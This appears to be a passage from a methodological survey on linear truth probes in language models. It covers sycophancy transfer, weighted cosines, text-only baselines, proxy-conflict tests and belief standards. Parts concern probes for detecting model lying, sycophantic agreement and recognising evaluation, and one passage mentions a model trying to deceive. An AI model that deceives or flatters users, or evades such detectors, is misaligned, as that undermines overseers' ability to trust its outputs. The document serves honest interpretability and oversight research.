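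The sycophancy result might also be explained by the model changing its mind when a self-described professor of physics suggests an answer. In that case, the new answer is not a lie, and a probe that follows the model's beliefs should not flag it. The model switched answers in only 8.5% of cases, and did so less often when it was confident in its first answer, as one would expect if some of the switches were changes of mind. Results were similar for questions that the model originally answered correctly. Switched answers to those questions are false, but the model may still believe them.

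Training a model to be a chat assistant seems to make transfer to sycophancy worse. Probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In the Qwen models, the directions for sycophancy and the other kinds of truth moved apart only with stronger regularisation, so the size of the effect depends partly on how the probe is fitted.

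*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) disputes the idea that sycophancy and ordinary falsehood use different mechanisms. It argues that trained probes pick up task-specific variation, whereas the difference in means captures only what the tasks share. The claim about trained probes is plausible, but the claim about the difference in means is too strong, because that difference includes every feature correlated with the label, as the formula $au + brv$ shows.

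### When are two truth directions similar?

Many claims about separate truth representations rest on low cosines between probe directions. Ying and colleagues show that the ordinary cosine can be misleading. The activations they studied had 8,192 entries, but nearly all the variation lay in fewer than 200 directions. A probe's weights along the other directions hardly affect its scores, yet they can dominate the cosine.

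They therefore weight the cosine by $\Sigma$, here the covariance of all the test activations, true and false together:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

For example, suppose the activations have variance 1 along one direction and 0.0001 along every other direction. Two probes both have weight 1 on the first direction. Each also has a component of length 3 in the remaining directions, and these two components are orthogonal. The probes' ordinary cosine is $1/(1+9) = 0.1$. Their weighted cosine is $1/(1 + 9 \times 0.0001)$, or more than 0.999, and they give almost the same scores.

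Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was near zero both for a pair that transferred very well (definitional to empirical, AUROC 0.99) and for one that transferred poorly (sycophancy to definitional, AUROC 0.60).

The figure of 98% is less remarkable than it looks. The numerator of the formula is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. So the weighted cosine is just the correlation between the two sets of scores. One of the two probes was trained on the test domain, where it is nearly perfect, so its scores are a close substitute for the labels. If we treat them as the labels and assume normally distributed scores with equal spread in each class, the formula from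 the section on likely text gives:

| Weighted cosine | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer AUROC | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

The points lie almost on a straight line, so a near-perfect linear fit is roughly what we should expect from any pair of probes, whatever features they read. The weighted cosine better describes how similar two probes are, but it doesn't explain why they differ.

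In Azizian and colleagues' data, the ordinary cosine accounted for only 35% of the variation in how much performance dropped, so low cosines are poor evidence that the underlying features are unrelated. This weakens one of their arguments, but it doesn't affect the drops themselves, which they measured directly.

### Removing one direction at a time

To separate general directions from specific ones, Ying and colleagues used repeated projection. They trained a probe on all the domains together, took its direction $v$ (scaled to length 1), and removed it from every activation:

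$$x' = x - (v \cdot x)\,v.$$

They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test in which the model lies about insider trading. The next four directions also did well across domains.

Ying and colleagues removed the directions shared across domains, including those shared only by smaller groups of domains, and then trained probes on one domain at a time. These probes were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance on most others. The researchers take this as proof that general and domain-specific truth directions coexist.

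Finding five general directions needn't mean there are five general features, because projection removes the probe's direction, which may differ from the feature's. In the earlier example, the probe tilted 37 degrees away from the truth direction to cancel interference. Removing that tilted direction would leave about 60% of the truth feature's length in the activations, and the next probe could use what remains, though it would separate true from false statements less cleanly.

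The domain-specific directions are even harder to interpret. A direction that separates true from false statements in only one domain is what we would expect from a proxy. It could reflect how Gemini phrases false definitions, for example. Ying and colleagues varied how they made statements false to reduce this risk, but they acknowledge that model-written data may contain spurious features. In a steering experiment, most of the domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while the general one reduced it. Repeated projection finds directions of different breadth but can't show which of them represent truth.

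In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues looked for directions shared by some domains but not all. They erased everything a linear probe could use to judge truth in one domain, then trained new probes on the other domains. The new probes still worked on their own domains but no longer transferred to some of the others. In a statistical model of these losses, most of the shared information lay in directions common to three to six domains, and there was no dominant direction common to all domains.

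They describe the result as a "patchwork" and say that the model mathematically validates their hypothesis. But in the model, a shared direction can only help transfer or leave it unchanged, so the model can't represent a feature that matches truth in one domain and falsehood in another. Marks and Tegmark propose such a feature in their third explanation. The patchwork is a reasonable summary of the data, but the analysis can't be evidence against an alternative that the model excludes.

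### One general feature or several added together?

Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that the general directions might be sums of domain-specific ones. A simple calculation shows how well such a sum could work. Suppose the model has a separate feature for each of $k$ kinds of statement. The features are at right angles and equally strong, and each varies only for its own kind. A probe that adds up all $k$ directions receives the useful signal from one of them and noise from all of them, so its separation between true and false is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$ than that of a probe for one kind:

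| Separation with one kind's own probe | $k = 7$ | $k = 41$ | A kind outside the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 standard deviations | AUROC 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 20 standard deviations | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte measured separations above 20 standard deviations in real activations, although that figure may be inflated. If it is even roughly right, one probe could handle 41 unrelated features almost perfectly. Good scores on the pooled datasets are therefore very weak evidence for a general feature, even when the test statements are new, as they were when Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe.

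Testing on a kind of statement that is missing from the training pool is much more informative. Liu and colleagues got an average accuracy of about 70% on such tests, which is hard to explain if the features are completely separate. This result doesn't establish a single general feature, because a new task may share narrower features with some of the 41 training datasets.

A stronger test would use two pools of datasets with nothing in common and compare the directions they produce. Suppose the model has a general truth feature of strength $a$, and each dataset adds its own unrelated proxy of strength $b$. Averaging over $n$ datasets leaves the truth feature unchanged but shrinks the combined length of the proxies to $b/\sqrt{n}$. The cosine between the difference-in-means directions from the two pools is then

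$$\frac{a^2}{a^2 + b^2/n}.$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the cosine rises from 0.20 for single datasets to 0.56 for pools of five and 0.83 for pools of twenty. If the model had only separate features, the cosine would stay near zero however large the pools were. With a patchwork, it would rise for some ways of dividing the datasets and not for others. On real activations, the weighted cosine would be the better measure, for the reasons given above.

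Probes trained on two large pools of datasets could also converge on a proxy that nearly all the datasets share, such as whether a statement is commonly believed. Deciding whether a general feature represents truth still requires statements for which truth and the proxy differ.

### Why predicting text might produce a truth feature

A general truth feature is more plausible if models have a reason to learn one. Ravfogel and colleagues propose that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore better predict the second.

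Their evidence from real text is thin. It comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events by whether they happened. About 2.1% of the events had the label "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both have that label about 0.04% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%. However, the label marks events that the article presents as not having happened. "The companies did not merge" can be an accurate report, so the figures may show that negated events, rather than false claims, cluster together.

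The toy model is more convincing because it shows how the proposed mechanism could work. Each training example has the form $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, where $x$ and $x'$ are subjects and $y$ and $y'$ are attributes, such as "the capital of France" and "Paris". Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability $\rho$, both attributes in an example are correct, and otherwise both are random. Whether the first pair is true therefore indicates how much the model should rely on the attribute it has memorized for $x'$ when it predicts $y'$.

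If there are many possible attributes, knowing whether the example is true saves the model an average of

$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits when it predicts the last attribute. The saving is a full bit at $\rho = 0.5$, but only about 0.08 bits at $\rho = 0.99$, the value in the main experiments.

With 512 subjects and 512 attributes, the one-layer transformer memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, but true and false examples became linearly separable only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. Before then, the model predicted the correct final attribute with near certainty even when the first pair was false. Its confidence in these cases fell at about the time the examples became separable.

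The mechanism compares the attribute the model has memorised for a subject with the attribute given in the text. Attention combines the first subject's vector with the vector of the attribute that follows it. If that attribute matches the memorised one, the two vectors largely cancel; otherwise the result is a longer vector. The network then rescales every vector to a standard length, which turns this difference in length into a difference in direction that a linear probe can detect.

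The separation still emerged when 99.9% of the examples were true, although it took longer. It did not emerge in the fully trained transformer when all the examples were true. Small transformers with up to nine layers went through the same two phases on ordinary sentences. In the pretrained model LLaMA-3-8B, putting false sentences instead of true ones before a factual sentence made the correct answer about 4.5 times less likely, as the hypothesis predicts.

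If falsehoods about one subject predict falsehoods about another, a shared truth feature is more useful than a separate one for each subject. This gives some support to Marks and Tegmark's third explanation. But in the toy model, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject in the training text. The same process could produce a feature for what most writers say, which in real text would sometimes differ from the truth. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each natural-language model on only one relation, such as where people work, so they leave open whether a truth feature learned from one relation would transfer to another.

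## Testing a probe with baselines and conflicting cases

An experimenter can test a truth probe for proxies without changing anything inside the model, using only statements, labels and activations. A control task checks whether the probe has memorised its examples. A text-only baseline shows how much of the score the wording explains. Conflicting cases show what the probe does when truth and a suspected proxy differ.

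### Control tasks

A probe can succeed at Hewitt and Liang's random-tag task, described in the first section, only by memorising which label goes with which word. A version for truth probes could give each city a random label and use it for every sentence about that city.

Control tasks help researchers choose between probes and between layers. Shrinking the hidden layer of a part-of-speech probe raised its selectivity from 4.5 points to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. In the language model ELMo, linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's advantage may exist because words are easier to identify there.

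But selectivity doesn't depend only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control-task accuracy fell substantially when the probed model had random weights, which shouldn't happen if the control measured only the probe's capacity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed label makes the task unlike real language, since "love" would always be a noun or always a verb.

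A bigger problem for truth probes, as the first section noted, is that random labels break the match with a proxy as well as the match with truth. The experimenter can fix this by shuffling labels only among examples that share the same value of the proxy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether an attempt at a question will recover or fail. The success rate depends on the position of the hidden state, so a probe could do well by reading position. The control shuffles labels within each position, which preserves the success rate there but breaks any other link between the hidden states and the labels. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

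For a truth probe, the experimenter would shuffle the truth labels among commonly believed statements and, separately, among the rest. If belief and truth agree on 97% of the statements, a control probe that reads belief perfectly still matches about 97% of the shuffled labels, so even a perfect truth probe can exceed its accuracy by only 3 points. If they agree on every statement, the shuffling changes no labels and the accuracy gap is zero whatever the probe reads. A positive gap shows that the probe reads something besides belief, but it may also read belief.

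Random labels are also useful when the experimenter computes a direction on one dataset and tests it on another, where memorising isn't a concern. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, re-examined difference-in-means directions that another researcher had computed from 204 pairs of prompts. They were meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated. Noël reversed the sign of each pair's difference at random, which removes the direction's meaning but leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged. Across four models and two prompt formats, the random directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. No model's original direction beat its random directions by two standard deviations under both formats.

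This is partly due to the scoring rule. The published score was the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer, in either direction, so a meaningless direction could score well by luck at any of dozens of layers. The two classes of test prompts also differed in many ways besides the intended one. Anyone who picks the best layer for a truth probe should also pick the best layer for the random-label version before comparing them.

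### What the wording alone predicts

In Noël's case, one class of test prompts was synthetic multiple-choice questions and the other was real user requests. A classifier given only which words each prompt contained separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar check on probes for sycophantic replies. A classifier based on word frequencies had AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91 on two sets of replies from Gemma-3-12B, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the activation probes.

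Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this kind of check into a scale. The floor is the score of a classifier that receives only a simple description of the input, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The normalised score is

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

For truth probes, Garg trained classifiers on the words, word pairs and short letter sequences in each statement, and set the ceiling to 1. Computing the floor requires no language model, so anyone can do it for a published probe if the statements, labels and data splits are available.

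A classifier that saw only the wording did little better than guessing on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets. It scored 46% on sentences about cities, 65% on Spanish translations and 62% on a set of common claims. But it scored 99% on "larger than" sentences and 97% on "smaller than" sentences, because it could learn from the training examples which number words go with "true" in which position. A high probe score within either of those two datasets is therefore almost no evidence about the model.

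Transfer is more informative, since wording learned on one dataset may be useless on another. Garg trained the text classifier on the same source data as each published difference-in-means probe and tested it, unchanged, on the same target:

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, LLaMA-2-13B | Probe, LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
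| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the top row, the normalised score is $(0.97-0.49)/(1-0.49) = 0.94$. This fits the earlier conclusion that these probes read more than the sizes of the numbers.

In the bottom two rows, unlike the others, the text classifier scored well below chance. It got every "smaller than" sentence wrong because it had learned which order of numbers makes a "larger than" sentence true, and that rule gives the wrong answer when "smaller" replaces "larger". The 13B probe did almost as badly, as expected if it also followed the order of the sizes. On negated cities, the text classifier failed because it had memorised some pairs of names, and every pair reappears in the negated dataset with the opposite label. The 70B probe scored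 about the same, probably for a different reason, since a model with knowledge of geography doesn't need to memorise the pairs. Garg doesn't normalise these two rows because a floor that low doesn't make sense on the scale.

The text-only baseline rules out cues that a classifier could learn from the dataset, but not association, likelihood or common belief, which a language model picks up in pretraining. The baseline's classifier learns only from the training statements, so it can't link Zagreb with Croatia unless it has seen that pair. A language model can make that link, so a probe that read only whether two names belong together would score close to 100% on affirmative sentences about cities, against a floor of 46%, and its normalised score would be nearly perfect.

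A stricter baseline could add the probability that a language model gives to each statement. Garg recommends reporting a series of increasingly rich baselines when no single one is the obvious choice. Log probability alone would give an AUROC of at least 0.99 on affirmative cities and translations, by the estimate in the section on likely text, so a truth probe could do almost no better. The useful datasets for testing a probe against this baseline would be number comparisons and mixtures of affirmative and negated sentences.

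If a probe does no better than a text baseline, the model may still represent the property being probed. Garg found that the wording of conversations predicted the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status of role-played users about as well as published activation probes did. But the conversations had been written to reveal those attributes, so the comparison couldn't show whether the model represents its user.

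### Changing only the suspected proxy

Klein compared probes that are equally accurate but depend on a proxy to different degrees. If the target $T$ and the proxy $N$ are each 0 or 1, the score $T + \alpha N$ has the same perfect AUROC as $T$ alone for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, because every example with $T = 1$ scores at least 1 and every example with $T = 0$ scores at most $\alpha$.

Klein's experiments concern sentiment and occupation, not truth. They used two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and four pairs of properties:

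- whether a restaurant review praises the service, with praise for the food as the proxy
- whether a biography describes a surgeon or a nurse, with gender as the proxy
- whether an Amazon review is negative, with words such as "not" and "never" as the proxy
- whether an Amazon review is negative, with the use of the first person as the proxy

For each pair, Klein trained 70 ordinary linear probes, which differed in layer, fitting method and regularisation, on samples in which the target and the proxy agreed 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Four measurements describe each probe:

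- **Decodability** is the AUROC for the target on test data with the same level of agreement as the training data. This is the usual measure of a probe.
- **Leakage** shows how well the score separates the two values of the proxy among examples with the same target. It is the distance of that AUROC from 0.5.
- **Conflict** is the AUROC for the target on examples where the target and the proxy disagree.
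- **Counterfactual sensitivity** is the average change in the score when an edit to the text changes only the proxy, divided by the average gap between the two target classes.

A score that equals $T$ has a decodability of 1, a leakage of 0, a conflict AUROC of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. The score $T + 0.5N$ has the same decodability and conflict AUROC, but its leakage and sensitivity are both 0.5. So without noise, conflicting cases reveal a proxy only if it outweighs the target. With noise, a smaller proxy also lowers the conflict AUROC, because it brings the two classes closer together.

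Crowd workers had written the edits to the restaurant reviews, and a language model made the others. In an edited biography, for instance, only the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name change. Two language models checked whether each edit left the target unchanged. Both accepted 93% of the biography edits but only 41% of the restaurant edits, so the restaurant results come from 86 pairs. As a placebo, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms, which typically changed the scores by only 0.01 to 0.06 of the gap between classes.

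These are the sensitivities of probes whose decodability was statistically equivalent to the best, after training on data with 90% agreement:

| Target and proxy | Qwen: probes | Qwen: sensitivity | Gemma: probes | Gemma: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 9 | 0.54–0.83 | 8 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Occupation and gender | 65 | 0.09–0.42 | 61 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative opinion and negation | 45 | 0.03–0.12 | 60 | 0.02–0.11 |
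| Negative opinion and first person | 27 | 0.11–0.22 | 49 | 0.06–0.25 |

In the worst case on restaurant reviews, rewriting what a review said about the food moved the "service" score 83% of the way to the other class. On biographies, equally accurate probes differed more than fourfold in sensitivity. The rank correlation between decodability and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings, so higher decodability didn't reliably go with lower sensitivity.

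Klein also checked whether the service probes responded to changes in service. The most accurate ones all did, by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap between classes, but their sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89. Similarly, a truth probe whose score changes when a statement becomes false may still respond to common belief.

### What makes a probe depend on a proxy

In the two Amazon settings, one proxy is naturally related to the target and the other isn't. Negation words appear in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones. The first person appears in 66% of negative reviews and 68% of positive ones, so it carries almost no information about opinion in ordinary reviews. Yet when Klein selected training data in which each feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, the typical probe became more sensitive to the first person (0.12 to 0.17) than to negation (0.05 to 0.06).

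The difference may be exaggerated. Removing a negation can sharpen an opinion, as when "not good" becomes "bad", and this pushes the score against the expected direction. Measured as an increase over training with 50% agreement, the figures are closer, at 0.11 to 0.16 for the first person and 0.09 to 0.11 for negation. Either way, the correlation in the probe's training data produced the dependence, even when it doesn't exist elsewhere. An experimenter testing a truth probe therefore can't dismiss a quirk of the dataset just because it has nothing to do with truth in general. If one language model wrote all the false statements, for example, the probe could plausibly be reading that model's style.

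Even after training with 50% agreement, food edits to restaurant reviews moved individual scores in Qwen by a median of 0.25 of the gap. Some scores rose and others fell, so the average shift was only 0.07.

It is less clear how much correlation a probe can tolerate. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and varied the correlation between two of these properties. Linear probes recovered the properties about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5 and got worse beyond that. But 0.5 isn't a safe limit in general, because Klein's 70% agreement corresponds to a correlation of only 0.4, and some of the most accurate restaurant probes trained at that level had a sensitivity of 0.54.

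### Choosing a probe with conflicting cases

Conflicting cases can also help an experimenter choose a better probe. Klein selected one probe by decodability and another by its AUROC on conflicting cases, using development data, and then measured both on separate test data. A third selection, also by conflicting cases, could include probes from which Klein had removed the directions associated with the proxy before fitting. These are the resulting sensitivities after training with 90% agreement, for Qwen and then Gemma:

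| Target and proxy | Chosen by decodability | Chosen by conflicting cases | The same, with proxy-removed probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.69, 0.41 | 0.54, 0.26 | 0.34, 0.11 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| Negative opinion and negation | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Negative opinion and first person | 0.17, 0.10 | 0.11, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.04 |

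Decodability fell only slightly, by at most 0.012 on average. Choosing by leakage worked less reliably and made the negation probes slightly more sensitive. The experimenter doesn't need edited text for any of these selections, but has to label the proxy as well as the target.

This makes conflicting cases a practical remedy when the experimenter can name the proxy, but they don't protect against other proxies. The "Are you being deceptive?" probe tested by von Klinski and colleagues passed the compliance test but failed the persona-belief test. A high score on conflicting cases alone can also mislead, because $N$ is always the opposite of $T$ on those cases, so a probe that reads "not $N$" gets a perfect score. The experimenter should therefore report scores on cases where the two properties agree as well.

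### Looking for proxies that nobody has named

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, in *Probing the Probes*, describe a test that doesn't require naming a proxy in advance. They worked with ResNet50, an image-recognition network, and 148 concepts such as "horse" and "car". For each concept, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. They then collected 50 of the probe's false positives, such as images without a horse that it had classified as "horse", and trained a second probe to distinguish them from other images without the concept.

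The second probe's training data contained no horses, yet such probes averaged 74% accuracy on the real task, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The mean cosine between the two directions was 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which appear in similar scenes.

The selection step could produce some of this result without any proxy. Suppose a network has a noisy "horse" feature and the first probe reads only that feature. The first probe's false positives would be the images where noise made the feature unusually high. The second probe would learn the same feature from them and classify real horses well. So the 74% result shows that a probe can detect a concept without examples of it, but it doesn't show how much of the first probe's accuracy comes from pastures and fences.

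In their other, more direct experiment, they replaced the background of each test image with a random one that didn't contain the concept. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for ordinary probes and from 80% to 54% for difference-in-means probes, but only from 63% to 59% for probes trained to locate the object within the image. Pasted images look unnatural, which may account for part of the decline, but that can hardly explain why the ordinary probes lost 28 points and the probes trained to locate the object lost 4.

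The false-positive procedure could still help generate hypotheses about truth probes. An experimenter could read the false statements that a probe scores highest and look for something they share, such as a formal style or a popular misconception. The experimenter could then use conflicting cases to test that property as a possible proxy.

### A worked plan for "commonly believed"

Suppose an experimenter has a truth probe trained on simple facts and suspects that it reads whether most people believe a statement. To test this, the experimenter needs new statements that cover all four combinations of true or false and widely believed or not. Editing the existing statements is enough for some other features, such as gender in a biography, where changing the pronouns leaves the occupation alone. But no edit to "Paris is in France" can make people stop believing it without changing the claim.

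Comparisons between places can supply all four combinations of truth and popular belief in a single format. "San Francisco is further west than Denver" is true, and most people would probably say so. "Reno is further west than Los Angeles" is also true, but many people would probably reject it, because California is on the coast and Nevada isn't. Reversing the names makes both statements false, and people would probably reject the first but believe the second.

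The experimenter can check which statements are true on a map, but needs a survey to find out what people believe. If the majority is wrong about one pair in twenty, finding 100 such pairs would mean asking about 2,000 pairs. At 30 answers per pair, that is 60,000 answers. A small set of conflicting pairs would make the AUROC noisy. With 25 true and 25 false conflicting statements, a probe that scores statements at random would have an AUROC between about 0.34 and 0.66 in 95% of samples. With 100 of each, the range narrows to about 0.42 to 0.58.

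The experimenter then applies the probe without refitting it, along with a text-only classifier trained on the same data as the probe. The classifier should be near chance. Ignoring noise, different kinds of probe would give these AUROCs:

| What the probe reads | Truth, where belief agrees | Truth, where belief conflicts | Belief, among true statements | Belief, among false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
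| Truth | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Belief | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Truth plus half of belief | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True and believed | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| True or believed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Not believed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns distinguish a probe that reads only truth from one that also gives some weight to belief. They also distinguish a probe that reads "true and believed" from one that reads "true or believed", which look identical in the first two columns. An AUROC of 1 doesn't show how large an effect is, so the experimenter should also report the difference in average probe score between believed and disbelieved statements as a fraction of the difference between true and false ones.

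Belief and likelihood probably go together in these sentences, so a probe that scores low on conflicting cases could be reading either one. The experimenter should therefore check the model's probability for each statement. The model may also make the popular mistake, so the experimenter should separately analyse the pairs the model gets wrong, for the reasons given at the end of the section on likely text.

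Some labels are already uncertain at this stage because many people have no opinion about Reno, and "not believed" could mean that they reject the claim or have never considered it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) raises a related problem about truth labels. A probe with only two outputs has to classify contested, underspecified or unfamiliar statements as true or false, although neither label fits.

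Labels become much harder to obtain as the believers become better informed:

| Suspected proxy | Conflicting cases needed | Source of the truth labels |
|---|---|---|
| Most people believe it | Popular misconceptions | Reference works |
| Educated people believe it | Surprising results in specialised fields | Specialists |
| Specialists believe it | Mistakes that specialists still make | None until someone discovers the mistake |

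Historical errors, such as the superseded theories that Sturgeon and colleagues used, don't fit the last row, because today's specialists reject them. Claims that researchers overturned after the model's training ended fit better, but nearly all the writers of its training text accepted those claims, so the model may have no information that they are false. A good truth probe would then be as likely to score low as one that reads expert opinion.

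Calculations partly solve this problem. Probably nobody has a belief about whether 7,319 × 486 is 3,557,034, but a computer can label the statement true. If the model can do the multiplication, a probe that works on such statements can't be reading a belief that people already hold. It could still be reading what a careful person would conclude after checking, which is the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe. To distinguish that from truth, the experimenter would need statements that people get wrong even after careful checking, and the experimenter would label those wrongly too.

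## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

The tests in the previous section compare a probe's scores with labels, so they can show only what information the activations contain. A model can carry information that doesn't affect its behavior. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. A linear decoder might recover the texture of the walls from the rat's brain activity, even though the texture doesn't affect where the rat goes.

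Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the problem with a forecaster who earns money by predicting stock prices and relies entirely on an uncle who is always wrong. When the uncle predicts a rise, the forecaster predicts a fall. The forecasts are accurate, but they are the opposite of what the uncle believes, and he buys stocks based on his own beliefs. A probe is like the forecaster because it is trained to match the labels, regardless of what the model does with the same activations.

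The uncle's predictions do affect his behaviour, but in the opposite direction to what they suggest. So a test has to show that changing an activation changes the model's output in the direction the probe's reading implies, not just that the output changes. This matters for the early-layer direction that ranks negated sentences backwards, because later layers may well use it with its sign reversed whenever the sentence contains "not".

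### Harding's conditions for a representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that activations represent a property:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

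A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about truth. If half of the statements are true, the label has an entropy of 1 bit. A probe's average loss, measured in bits, is an upper limit on the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation, so a loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about truth. A proxy can carry this much information too. If a property matches truth on 95% of true statements and 95% of false ones, it leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty and so carries 0.71 bits about truth.

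To test whether a model uses a property, the experimenter changes an activation so that every plausible probe for that property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions as before. If the model uses the property, its output should then get worse in the expected way. For example, after "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Removing the information that the subject is singular should move both towards 50%. If the model switched to "was" instead, the intervention must have damaged something else.

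The misrepresentation test tries to correct a model's mistake by changing its activations. Suppose the language model BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher thinks this is because BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, changing the activation so that probes read "noun" should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

The hardest requirement for a truth probe is that intervening with it leaves other properties unchanged. If truth and common belief agree on every example, probes for the two are identical, so no intervention based on them can change one without the other. Harding accepts that when properties are correlated in the training data, it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which one the activations represent. One remedy in the same paper is to intervene only on inputs where the properties differ, which here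 means statements where truth and common belief conflict.

### Standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when a representation is enough like a belief to deserve the name. They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the decoded values are mostly right on statements that the model should know about.
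- **Coherence:** the values fit together logically, and rewording a statement without changing its meaning doesn't change its value.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding works across different subjects. A direction whose sign flips from one subject to another doesn't meet this standard.
- **Use:** the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

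Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy as a condition because true beliefs should help to explain why a model performs well. They include uniformity mainly because researchers need it to read the model's beliefs about new subjects. They leave out misrepresentation because anything that represents truth can assign a statement the wrong truth value. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops that condition but keeps versions of information and use.

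In an imaginary example, someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers pushed the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model started to recommend the newspaper, that would be evidence that it had been using the belief. But Herrmann and Levinstein warn that use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, because nobody knows the model's overall algorithm. A model trying to deceive someone, for instance, would also do better with true beliefs, but would write very different things from an honest model.

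### Which standards a proxy can meet

| | "The two names belong together" | "The text is probable" | "Most people believe it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on simple affirmative facts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coherence | Fails on negation | Fails on negation | Mostly |
| Uniformity | Fails on number comparisons | Fails on number comparisons | Yes |
| Use | Possible | Very likely | Possible |

Probability almost certainly meets the general requirement that the model use the feature, because the model predicts text. This does not show whether the model also relies on probability when it judges statements.

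A probe that reads common belief does well on every standard, but testing its coherence on claims that divide people could expose it. Suppose 60% of people believe claim A and 60% believe an unrelated claim B, with neither belief affecting the other. Only 36% then believe both. A probe that read "most people believe it" would accept A and B separately but reject "A and B", which a coherent representation of truth wouldn't do. With simple facts that 99% of people believe, about 98% believe any two of them, so the probe would accept the combined claim too. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, researchers can test coherence without knowing which claims are true, so they could run this test on disputed questions. The test wouldn't catch a probe that read the beliefs of one consistent person.

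### Adding the probe direction to the activations

Marks and Tegmark tested directly whether the model uses what the probe reads. They first looked for the activations that affect the model's judgement. They gave the model two labelled statements followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one position and layer at a time. The answer moved towards TRUE when they copied activations from the city's name, the end of the statement, or the end of the prompt. They concentrated on the activations at the end of the statement because those seemed most likely to represent a judgement of the whole statement.

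Next they used directions from probes fitted on one dataset to alter the model's judgement of Spanish translations. The prompt again contained two labelled examples. They added the probe direction to the activations at the end of each false statement and subtracted it at the end of each true one. They scaled the direction so that adding it to the average false statement's activations would give the same probe output as the average true statement.

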